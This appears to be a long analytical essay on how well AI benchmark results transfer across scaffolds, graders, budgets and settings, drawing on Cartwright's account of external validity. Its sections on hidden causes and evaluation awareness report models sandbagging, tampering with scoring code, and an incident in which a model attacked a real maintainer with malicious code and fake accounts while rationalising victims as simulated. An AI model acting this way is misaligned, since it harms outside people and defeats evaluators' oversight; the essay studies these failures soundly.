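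The scaffold's effect clearly differed between models, and a test for interaction gave *p* < 0.0001 no matter how Starace handled the spoiled runs. Two leading models also changed order on the harder questions. The reported differences imply that GPT-5.5 scored about 76% with ReAct and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 69%, but when the models planned first, Gemini scored 86.0% and GPT-5.5 82.2%. There were only 86 harder questions, so this reversal could be partly noise, though the evidence for an interaction in general is much stronger.

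Starace registered predictions before running the tests, and several were wrong. One was that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and three for Opus 4.7, but not on the harder ones, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Another prediction was that planning first would help on tasks with files to read. It generally didn't, though there were only 16 such questions. We should expect such failures if there is no rule for combining a model's contribution with a scaffold's.

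Training can make a model depend on one scaffold. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four open models that other developers had fine-tuned (trained further) to fix software bugs. Two had been trained on records of agents working in a scaffold called OpenHands. The researchers built software that lets any model run inside an unmodified scaffold, and gave each model one attempt at each of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the percentage fixed.

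| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, not fine-tuned | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, not fine-tuned | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Nebius scores 27 points higher than SWE-Lego in OpenCode and 17 points lower in mini-swe-agent. On a test of 500 bugs, that reversal is far too large to be noise. The researchers measured all four of these scores themselves. The OpenHands scores for the fine-tuned models come from earlier reports, so a fall from the first column to the others may partly reflect different testing.

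SWE-Lego scored 8.4% because it wrote its commands in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, and in most runs it took no action. Two other models at first failed completely in Claude Code because of a limit on text length. The researchers fixed that problem and reported the new scores, but they left the format mismatch in. Either choice is defensible, although a reader who sees only the table can't tell whether 8.4% reflects a lack of skill at fixing bugs or a mismatch that an engineer might remove.

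Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the divergence between scaffolds to fine-tuning because the two original models' scores vary less. That difference is clear in points but less clear in ratios, since Qwen3-32B's score in mini-swe-agent was only 28% of its OpenHands score, a smaller share than for any of the fine-tuned models. Scores seem to depend on the scaffold even before fine-tuning, although fine-tuning can make this worse.

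In the same paper, asking models to write a plan before starting work had an effect that looks almost additive. The researchers tried this with two of the fine-tuned models in both Claude Code and OpenCode, and the four gains were 2.4, 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8 points. Each gain is about ten bugs out of 500, so we shouldn't read much into how closely they agree, but a firm could reasonably expect a similar small gain in a third scaffold.

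Rankings do not always reverse when the scaffold changes. Starace cites work by Ndzomga (2026) on 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but the rank order stayed stable. This is compatible with the other results if the models in a large collection differ so much that most scaffold changes don't alter their order. A buyer choosing between two models with similar scores has less reason to expect their order to hold.

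### Averages that hide an interaction

Pooled results from safety tests can hide all of this. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Each model answered the questions directly and then in three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored responses.

Averaged over models and benchmarks, the safety score fell by only 0.8 points with ReAct, and by the same amount with a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. It fell by 7.3 points with map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, has the model work on each part separately and then combines the results.

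On the sycophancy questions alone, map-reduce raised scores by an average of only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. The average is small because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancel. Over all four benchmarks, DeepSeek V3.2 was safer than Llama 4 when they answered directly (70.2% against 67.0%) and much less safe with map-reduce (55.1% against 67.9%). Gringras also calculates that the type of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, but a scaffold could still make a large difference to the one model a company plans to use.

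Much of the loss from map-reduce came from missing answer options. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and when the scaffold split them up, it usually didn't pass the options on to the separate parts. In a check on 200 questions, putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. So part of the 7.3-point loss comes from a change in the questions rather than in how safely the models behave.

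A model ranking can reverse when the question format and the grader change together. Gringras gave five models matched questions with and without answer options. With the options, GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model, scoring 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus 4.6 (higher is less sycophantic). Without them, Opus was the least sycophantic, scoring 75.0% against 60.0% for GPT-5.2. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from the format and how much from the grader.

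The critic scaffold's effect depended on the type of question. Some passages in the bias benchmark contain the answer, and others don't, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. The critic raised accuracy on passages without an answer from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it on passages with one from 84.9% to 67.9%. A hiring firm and a newspaper archive would have very different mixtures of these questions, so the same scaffold could raise accuracy for one and lower it for the other.

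One reason for caution is that Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software, and Opus 4.6 was also one of the models tested. Excluding its results reduces the average loss from map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6, but the effect of scaffolds still differs strongly between models.

### Token budgets

Evaluators have to stop an agent at some point, and where they stop it affects the score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a study by Folkerts and colleagues (2026) in which the performance of cybersecurity agents rose log-linearly with the number of tokens they used, over several orders of magnitude. In other words, each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount:

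$$\text{score} = u + v\,\log_{10} T,$$

where *T* is the number of tokens and *v* is the gain from a tenfold increase. A score from such a test is one point on a rising line. If an attacker can afford ten times the evaluator's budget, the evaluator's score is too low by *v*.

The change is additive if every model has the same *v*. If not, the lines can cross. For example, suppose one model scores 20% with a million tokens and gains 10 points per tenfold increase, while another scores 25% and gains five. They draw level at 10 million tokens, and beyond that the first model scores higher. Scores can rise log-linearly whether or not the models share the same *v*, so an evaluator has to measure the slope for each model.

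Kirgis and colleagues point out in a footnote that the problem a tight budget causes depends on the claim. If a benchmark is supposed to measure an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, a limit that cuts the agent off makes the measurement wrong. If it is supposed to measure one particular model, scaffold and budget, the measurement is fine but hard to apply to anyone with a different budget. This agrees well with the relational view of test results, since whether a score of 30% is accurate depends on what it is supposed to measure.

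### Graders and simulated users

In τ-bench, an agent serves customers played by another language model. The grader compares the database the agent leaves behind with the one that the correct actions would have produced. Chen (2026) found in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* that the grader produces the second database by resetting the first and carrying out the correct actions on it, and never restores the agent's version. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, which doesn't read the database again, but Chen's testing software did, so it was comparing the correct solution with itself.

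Over 4,320 runs, that software had recorded a success rate of 94.3%. When Chen replayed the recorded actions on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by between 24 and 34 points and changed which agent ranked first. Because the error varied by agent, subtracting the average of about 29 points from every score would have left the wrong agent in first place. This kind of interaction rules out only a flat correction. Chen could still regrade each run because the records had survived.

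A few simple checks would catch faults of this sort. An agent that does nothing should fail, the reference solution should pass, and grading should not change the data. When Chen planted seven kinds of fault in graders, eight such checks detected every kind.

Chen also changed the simulated customer's language to Chinese. Overall success did not clearly differ, but one agent's breakdown rate changed by a factor of two to ten. In a second task domain, the language change had the opposite effect. The effect of the customer's language therefore depended on both the agent and the subject of the conversation, which could not be seen from the overall success rate.

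### Hidden causes of success and failure

To find out why a score changed, someone has to read the logs, or transcripts, of the runs. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs, compared their findings with reports from other evaluators, and classified the hidden causes.

Some shortcuts make an agent look more capable than it is. Agents have found the answers to security challenges on blogs, copied a bug fix from the project's later history, and altered the code that scores them. In July 2026 UK AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Other problems make an agent look less capable than it is. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. An overly strict grader lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. Refusals also usually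 count as failures, even though the model may be able to do the task.

Kirgis and colleagues found in a case study of τ-bench's airline tasks that faulty and ambiguous tasks had led evaluators to underestimate agents by nearly 50% on pass^5, the chance of succeeding in all five attempts. They also found that respectable pass rates hid failures that would probably be catastrophic in real customer service.

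Logs are useful for prediction because they can show why an agent succeeded or failed, and some of those causes may not be present in deployment. An agent that copied a fix from the project's later history will get no such help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet. An agent that failed because it lacked a tool may do well at a firm that supplies it. Two agents that both scored 40% could therefore perform quite differently in the same office, and rerunning the benchmark wouldn't reveal the difference. But reading logs takes judgement, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be what determined its actions. Kirgis and colleagues accept that log analysis is imperfect but argue that it is much cheaper than running more evaluations.

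### When a model recognises the test

In all the experiments so far, the set-up remains a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In an early example from Schoen and colleagues (2025), which Kirgis and colleagues quote, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrong because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

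Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) measured how often such recognition occurs. They gave eight recent models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a permitted target, and recorded whether the model attacked anyone else. They also searched the models' written reasoning for suspicion that the task was an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as intended) and for suspicion that the surroundings were simulated.

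Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of cases. Measured awareness therefore depends heavily on the set-up. Neither figure directly measures how aware Mythos 5 is, because a model may recognise a test without writing it down, and asking about a task's purpose may suggest the idea of a test.

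Suspicion of simulation varied even more. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for every other model.

The two suspicions distort results in opposite directions. A test may overstate the danger if the model attacks more readily than it would in the real world because it thinks no real person is at risk, and understate it if the model holds back because it thinks someone is checking its conduct. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer Anthropic models also suspected an alignment evaluation much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment.

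### The October 2026 replays

These researchers were following up an incident in UK AISI's own testing. In July 2026, Mythos 5 was working on a security challenge, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off, when it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

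During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated. If that belief caused the attack, better information should have prevented it. The replays tested this. An agent on a long task works from a summary of its work so far, and the researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission. They inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the outside world's responses, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

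Mythos 5's answers to the questions changed as expected. After about four added statements, its answers were more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 statements, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

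The last result suggests that the summary's content did make a difference. An explicit prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, while no amount of information about who would suffer stopped it in any run. This is more worrying for a company that relies on an agent to infer its limits from the facts than for one that states the limits outright, although three failures in 25 is still a lot for an attack on a stranger.

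Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers identified in Mythos 5's justifications also favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". If they are right, Mythos 5's stated belief that this was only a simulation came partly from its attempt to finish the task, and we can't treat that belief as an independent cause that a more realistic test would remove.

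Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked, and the researchers think this may be partly because it was more suspicious that it was in an alignment test. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers just asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

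The replays are also simulations, so they share the weakness they were designed to study. They are still good evidence that a model's answers about a situation can be a poor guide to how it acts in that situation. An evaluator who had only asked Mythos 5 questions would have concluded that it understood the limits of its task.

### Can a component that notices the test have stable capacities?

A magnet pulls equally hard inside and outside a laboratory, and Cartwright's account needs components that are stable in this way. If a model acts differently when it recognises a test, being in a test is one of the conditions that affect the result. An evaluator can try all 50 combinations of ten scaffolds and five graders and find that the result hardly changes. But if the model recognises every combination as a test, the evaluator can't tell from the data how it acts when it doesn't recognise a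 test.

A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test still seems to have stable capacities. Its weights are the same in both settings, and recognition of a test is just another input. Cartwright herself insists that a capacity can show itself in many ways, depending on the circumstances. A driver who slows down near speed cameras has the same car and the same skill on every road. But evaluators want to predict behaviour in deployment, and this kind of stability doesn't let them do so from test results alone. Someone who has observed the driver only near cameras can't tell how fast the driver goes elsewhere.

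Evaluators can check in the laboratory whether a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. They can vary how realistic the set-up is and see whether behaviour changes, or compare runs in which the model's output mentions a possible test with runs in which it doesn't. The second comparison is weaker, because whatever prompts those mentions may also affect the behaviour directly. It is also of little use if a new model's output mentions a possible test in nearly every run, since few runs remain for comparison.

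### What a model can do and what it chooses to do

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes capability evaluations, which test what models can do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether models will misbehave when they have the opportunity. If a model recognises that it is being tested, that affects the two kinds of evaluation differently.

Success in a capability test is fairly safe evidence that a model has the ability. If a model breaks into a well-built practice network without cheating, it can do so under those conditions, whether or not it thought it was being tested. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognized the test and held back, as o3 considered doing in the physics test.

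Neither good nor bad conduct in a test can be assumed to carry over to deployment, because restraint may depend on the model recognising the test, and misbehaviour may depend on it taking the victims for simulations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of four leading models sabotaging safety research when they worked as coding assistants. This is reassuring about deployment only to the extent that the models would have behaved the same way without recognising a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model says that its surroundings are simulated. The July incident supports this recommendation, since a model can say this and be wrong. In earlier incidents that Anthropic investigated, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet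 access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

Two models can also get the same result when one is unable to do the task and the other chooses not to. In the 100 simulated challenges, both GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 delivered malicious code to outsiders in 0% of runs. Opus 5.5's main stated reason for stopping was that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles. If those reasons are accurate, an easier target could raise GPT-5.5's rate above zero without any change in the model, while Opus 5.5's rate depends more on whether it would still stop when it didn't suspect a test.

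## The evidence that capability is general

Although the reversals between scaffolds suggest that test results carry over poorly from one arrangement to another, a model that does better on mathematics questions usually also does better at science questions, coding and customer service. This pattern would be surprising if each score were only a fact about the set-up that produced it. Several studies have measured how closely scores on different tests agree, and their findings are the best evidence for crediting results to the model.

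### Scores that rise together

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests every model with the same software. Eight of the twelve benchmarks cover areas such as academic knowledge and scientific coding. The other four are "economic" benchmarks, which stand in for paid professional work or work with tools. Among the 96 model configurations with a score on all twelve, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

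Zhu then used factor analysis, a method for explaining many correlated scores by a few hidden quantities. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found something similar for 156 models and ten benchmarks, but its data came from the same leaderboard, so it isn't an independent check. A 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, which Zhu cites, is a better check. It found an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models and twelve tests.

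Zhu applied a harder test than correlation by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting the models' scores on it from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained about 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead raised this to about 81%, although that advantage disappeared with some statistical methods. The eleven always included the other economic benchmarks, so the result doesn't quite show that exam scores predict professional work, but it does show that a single average can predict much of the variation on a benchmark left out of it.

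Researchers don't agree on how many abilities lie behind the scores. Zhu lists studies that found one, three and eight factors, and the number depends partly on the statistical rule for deciding when to stop counting factors. Some pairs of tests are also barely correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one component explains 90% of the variation on five benchmarks, but it reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge. That correlation may be based on very few models.

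A bigger problem is that newer AI models tend to be better at everything, so scores on different benchmarks may rise together just because of release date. Shoe size and vocabulary rise together in children for a similar reason, since both rise with age. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered the factor's share of the variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range includes no drop at all. So release date probably doesn't fully explain the general factor. But the factor should help less in choosing between two models released in the same month than in choosing between a 2024 model and a 2026 one.

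### One scale for models and tests

If one quantity explains most scores, we can try to measure it. The simplest latent-ability model, which statisticians call the Rasch model, gives each AI model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*. The probability of a correct answer is

$$p = \frac{\exp(\theta - b)}{1 + \exp(\theta - b)}.$$

A model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1, a 50% chance at difficulty 2 and a 27% chance at difficulty 3. Only the difference between *θ* and *b* matters, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave the chances the same.

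*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, giving each one a difficulty and a slope that controls how quickly scores rise with ability. It uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The common scale makes up for the missing scores, so two models can be compared even if nobody has run them on the same test.

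The fit is good for such a simple model. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explains 81% of the variation on average, although the researchers used those same scores to fit it. Comparing the scale with METR's time horizon is a more informative check. The ability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon about a third longer than the one METR measured. METR uses long agent tasks and its own scaffolds, so this is some of the best evidence that the scale captures more than skill at answering exam questions. But both measures rise with release date, so time is a confounder here too.

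The exceptions have a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the scale predicts on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names the second dimension in the data after the Claude models' profile. A firm that wants a model for one kind of work could therefore choose badly if it used the general score alone. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that real products often use different set-ups from the tests.

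### Difficulty inferred from failure

Voudouris and colleagues object that latent-ability models usually infer ability and difficulty from the same table of successes and failures. A question that needs an obscure fact can have the same difficulty score as one that needs a long calculation, so the score doesn't show why a question is hard. A new question also can't be scored until some AI systems have tried it, which seriously limits the method's use for a firm that wants to predict performance on its own tasks.

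They add that the estimates depend on which models are in the data, whereas one system's ability shouldn't depend on which others were tested. How much this matters in practice is less clear. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) refitted a Rasch model after removing one AI model at a time, and the order of the questions by difficulty hardly changed (rank correlation of at least 0.978). This is a mild test, because nearly all the same models remain each time, and the paper doesn't claim that the order would hold for a completely new group.

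The objection does little damage to Ho and colleagues' use of their scale to track progress, but it matters much more for predicting performance on new tasks. A good reply is to rate the difficulty of tasks without looking at how AI models perform. METR does this by measuring how long the tasks take humans. A much more detailed attempt appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. José Hernández-Orallo is an author of both that study and the paper that makes the objection.

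### Ability profiles

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. Levels run from 0 to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, each extra level means about a tenth as many people could answer. A classic false-belief puzzle might get level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

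GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written rubrics with examples. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of the questions and discussed their larger disagreements until they settled them. GPT-4o's agreement with the researchers' final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 generally counts as good.

The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for natural science. They calculated each model's success rate at each level of demand and fitted a falling curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%, and the 18 abilities together make up its profile.

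Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, had an ability score of 4.3 for natural science and an average score of 62% on the same questions. If someone padded the test with hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability score would stay at 4.3. This stability is an advantage over a benchmark score.

A profile can also explain results that seem to conflict. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored very differently on four benchmarks that supposedly all test reasoning:

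| Benchmark | Score | What the questions demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Little reasoning (typically levels 1 and 2) |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | More reasoning |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more science |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning at around level 4 or 5 |

Someone would probably say this model can reason if they saw only its GSM8K results, and that it can't if they saw only its OlymMATH Hard results.

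Rating the demands independently answers the objection that the method is circular, but Voudouris and colleagues also want evaluators to vary the demands deliberately. Zhou and colleagues instead sorted existing questions. Questions that are high in one demand are often high in others, so a failure that looks like weak logic may have another cause. GPT-4o rated the demands and was also the model whose successes were easiest to predict, so its ratings might partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o. The effect is probably not large, because ratings by another model, DeepSeek-V3, gave similarly good predictions.

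### Predicting success on unseen tasks

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the 15 models to estimate the chance that the model will succeed on a question. The classifier uses the question's demand levels and a rating of how easy the answer is to guess. They compared it with two classifiers that use the question's text instead. One works from a numerical summary of the words, and the other is a small Llama model that they fine-tuned.

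Their main measure is the chance that a classifier gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, as does predicting the model's average score for every question. On new questions from familiar tasks, the demand-based classifier reached about 0.84, about the same as the fine-tuned Llama. When the researchers held back whole tasks, it reached 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the Llama and 0.74 for the word summary. When they held back whole benchmarks, it fell to 0.75, and the other two fell much further. On these new benchmarks, the demand-based classifier's probabilities differed from actual success rates by about four percentage points on average.

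These are good results, especially since the demand-based classifier trains in seconds, while the Llama took around 300 hours on a graphics processor. A figure of 0.75 is high enough to help decide which model should handle a question, but too low to trust any one answer when a mistake would be serious. Given one success and one failure, the classifier ranks the failure higher about one time in four.

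However, only the questions were new. Every model answered text questions with definite answers, without tools or a system prompt, and the same two language models graded the answers. The researchers dropped about 12% of the questions because the graders didn't clearly agree. So the study supports transfer between tasks within one set-up, but it didn't test a change of scaffold, tools or grader.

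It also falls a little short of what Cartwright asks of a capacity in exact science. The ability profile has a definite strength, and the demands are defined independently of the model's failures. But the forecasts come from the classifiers rather than the profiles, and each classifier needs thousands of one model's results to learn how the demands combine, whereas physicists add forces by the same rule for every body.

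### Rankings on a new test

A buyer choosing between models may need only their ranking, and the evidence from image recognition is encouraging. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but with unrelated categories and noisy labels taken from web captions. They trained six well-known designs from scratch on each dataset. The best accuracy was about 85% on ImageNet and about 50% on ImageNot, but the six designs ranked in the same order. However, these designs span a decade of rapid progress, so the gaps between them were large. Salaudeen and Hardt also retrained and tuned each design on the new data, which a firm usually doesn't do when it deploys a finished language model.

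Language models rank less consistently across tests. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks. It measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average *τ* was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs on average. When the researchers gave every model the same fine-tuning for each benchmark before testing, the average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs.

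A likely reason is that developers prepare their models to different degrees for the kinds of task in benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, showed that this distorts comparisons between models even when no test questions have leaked. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found the same pattern on two mathematics tests, which ranked the models differently until every model had practised the task. This is evidence that models have a potential more general than their scores. But for a firm that uses a model as delivered, the ranking from before the extra practice is the one that applies.

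Other recent results are mixed. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared a translated knowledge test with exams written in the local language. For three of the exams, *τ* was between 0.87 and 0.89 across 29 models, and the top five were identical. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 text-embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and sorting, and found that the rankings carried over from a synthetic library collection to two real ones. But in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a model's rank on commonsense tests typically differed by six or seven places from its rank on the tasks people might use those tests to choose a model for. Many of those models were old and small, such as OPT and Pythia.

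*Gold vs. Translation* cautions that high agreement may only reflect strong models doing well on most tests. That would make it harder to tell whether a translated test measures local knowledge, but it would help a buyer, because a model that does well on one test would probably do well on others.

Two tests can agree closely overall and still disagree on the comparison that matters. If they rank 29 models and disagree only on the order of the top two, they agree on 405 of 406 pairs and *τ* is 0.995, but a buyer choosing between those two would still get the wrong answer. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) ranks models by an estimate of how much of their performance persists on average across benchmarks and scaffolds. This ranking differs from the published one because a raw score also reflects the conditions a model happened to be tested in.

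### Agreement between tests of the same kind

Scores on different tests may also correlate because the tests are alike. Many benchmarks set a clear, self-contained task with one right answer that a program checks. A model that is good at following answer formats would score higher on all of them, which would raise the correlations even if the underlying abilities had little in common. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its single factor partly as a sign that current benchmarks keep measuring the same thing.

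Format can't be the whole explanation, because Ho and colleagues' scale, which is based mostly on short questions, is linked to METR's horizon, which is based on long agent tasks. The economic benchmarks that Zhu could predict also include GDPval, which rates models on professional work with an Elo score, the rating system used in chess, instead of a percentage of right answers. Large differences between models seem to carry over between quite different tests, so it is reasonable to credit part of a result to the model. But researchers have much less evidence about work with unclear goals and no agreed way to score it, where format would matter most.

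### Stable order, stable rates, stable effects

Even if the ranking of AI models stays the same across tasks, their success rates can change. In the Rasch model, two AI models with abilities of 1 and 2 succeed on 73% and 88% of questions of difficulty 0, but on only 5% and 12% of questions of difficulty 4. A firm that expected 88% from the better model would get 12% if its tasks were as hard as the second set. To predict the rate, the firm also has to know how demanding its own tasks are. Zhou and colleagues' rubrics could help with this for text questions, but they would need new scales for agents that use tools.

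A stable success rate doesn't guarantee a stable effect either. A model might fix 80% of bugs both in a test and at a software firm, but if the firm's engineers would have fixed the same bugs that day anyway, adding the model would hardly change how many get fixed. The effect depends on what would have happened without the model, and neither a correlation between benchmarks nor an ability profile contains that information. Zhu says that tests of this kind use only leaderboard scores and leave open whether those scores predict performance on realistic professional tasks.

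## What a result needs before it supports a prediction elsewhere

Governments and charities had to judge whether results from one setting would hold in another long before anyone tested language models. Much of their evidence comes from randomized trials, which assign a programme by chance to some people, schools or villages and compare them with others that go without it. A good trial can establish that the programme helped somebody in the study. Officials elsewhere want to know whether it would help their own people, given how they would run it.

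In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, Cartwright (2012) separates three claims that she thinks economists often conflate: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. These match the three claims about a model that fixes software bugs. A trial is good evidence that a policy works somewhere, but Cartwright argues that much more is needed to show that it will work for us. Her main example is a programme that worked in one country and failed in another.

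### A nutrition programme in two countries

In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a programme combined extra food and health care with lessons for pregnant women on how to feed their children. It covered rural areas with about nine million people, in the districts with the worst nutrition. Malnutrition fell significantly, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the same areas.

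The World Bank also funded a project in Bangladesh modelled on the Indian one. After six years, Save the Children UK found that malnutrition was as common in the project's areas as outside them. The teaching had worked to some extent, since carers in the project's areas generally knew more about feeding children.

Cartwright relies on the standard account of what went wrong. Families often gave the project's food to the child and passed the child's usual share to someone else, so the child ate no more than before. The project also taught mothers, who often didn't decide what their children ate. In rural Bangladesh men do the shopping, and when a wife lives with her mother-in-law, the mother-in-law runs the women's side of the household.

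People produced this account after the failure, when reasons are easier to find. But it fits the otherwise puzzling finding that carers had learned the lessons and the children were no better nourished. The designers could probably have foreseen part of the problem. Howard White, who described the role of mothers-in-law, says that reading anthropology brought it to light.

### Four requirements

Cartwright thinks that a result from one place supports a prediction about another only if four things are true:

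- The same causal principle holds in both places.
- The target has the support factors, which are the other things the cause needs in order to act.
- The concrete things in the target fit the abstract descriptions in the shared principle.
- An unbroken chain of causes leads from the policy to the outcome.

The shared principle is hard to establish because causal principles depend on the arrangement that produces them, as Cartwright argued in her earlier work on nomological machines. She found three toasters on sale in Oxford that were designed for the same job but had different insides. Two human populations may be more alike than three toasters, and Cartwright accepts that assumption if there is good evidence for it in the case at hand. Principles can also stop holding when governments use them. Chicago School economists argued that a government acting on a regularity is likely to change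 the habits and preferences behind it.

Mexico's Progresa programme paid mothers who went to prenatal appointments, had their children's nutrition checked and kept the children in school. About thirty countries have adopted something similar. According to Progresa's founder, Santiago Levy, such a scheme will obviously fail in many places that want one. Some of them lack a support factor, the clinics that mothers would have to visit. The designers in Bangladesh knew that a mother can't use advice about food if she has no food, so the project supplied some.

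The project ran into trouble in Bangladesh because mothers and the project's food did not fit the same abstract descriptions there as in Tamil Nadu. The designers presumably expected that in both countries, children would be better nourished if their mothers knew more about nutrition and the project supplied food. That held in Tamil Nadu but not in Bangladesh. A more abstract principle could hold in both, namely that children do better when they get extra food and when the people who choose the food, share it out and put the child's interests first know more about nutrition. In Tamil Nadu, mothers were those people, and the project's food was extra. In Bangladesh, neither was generally true.

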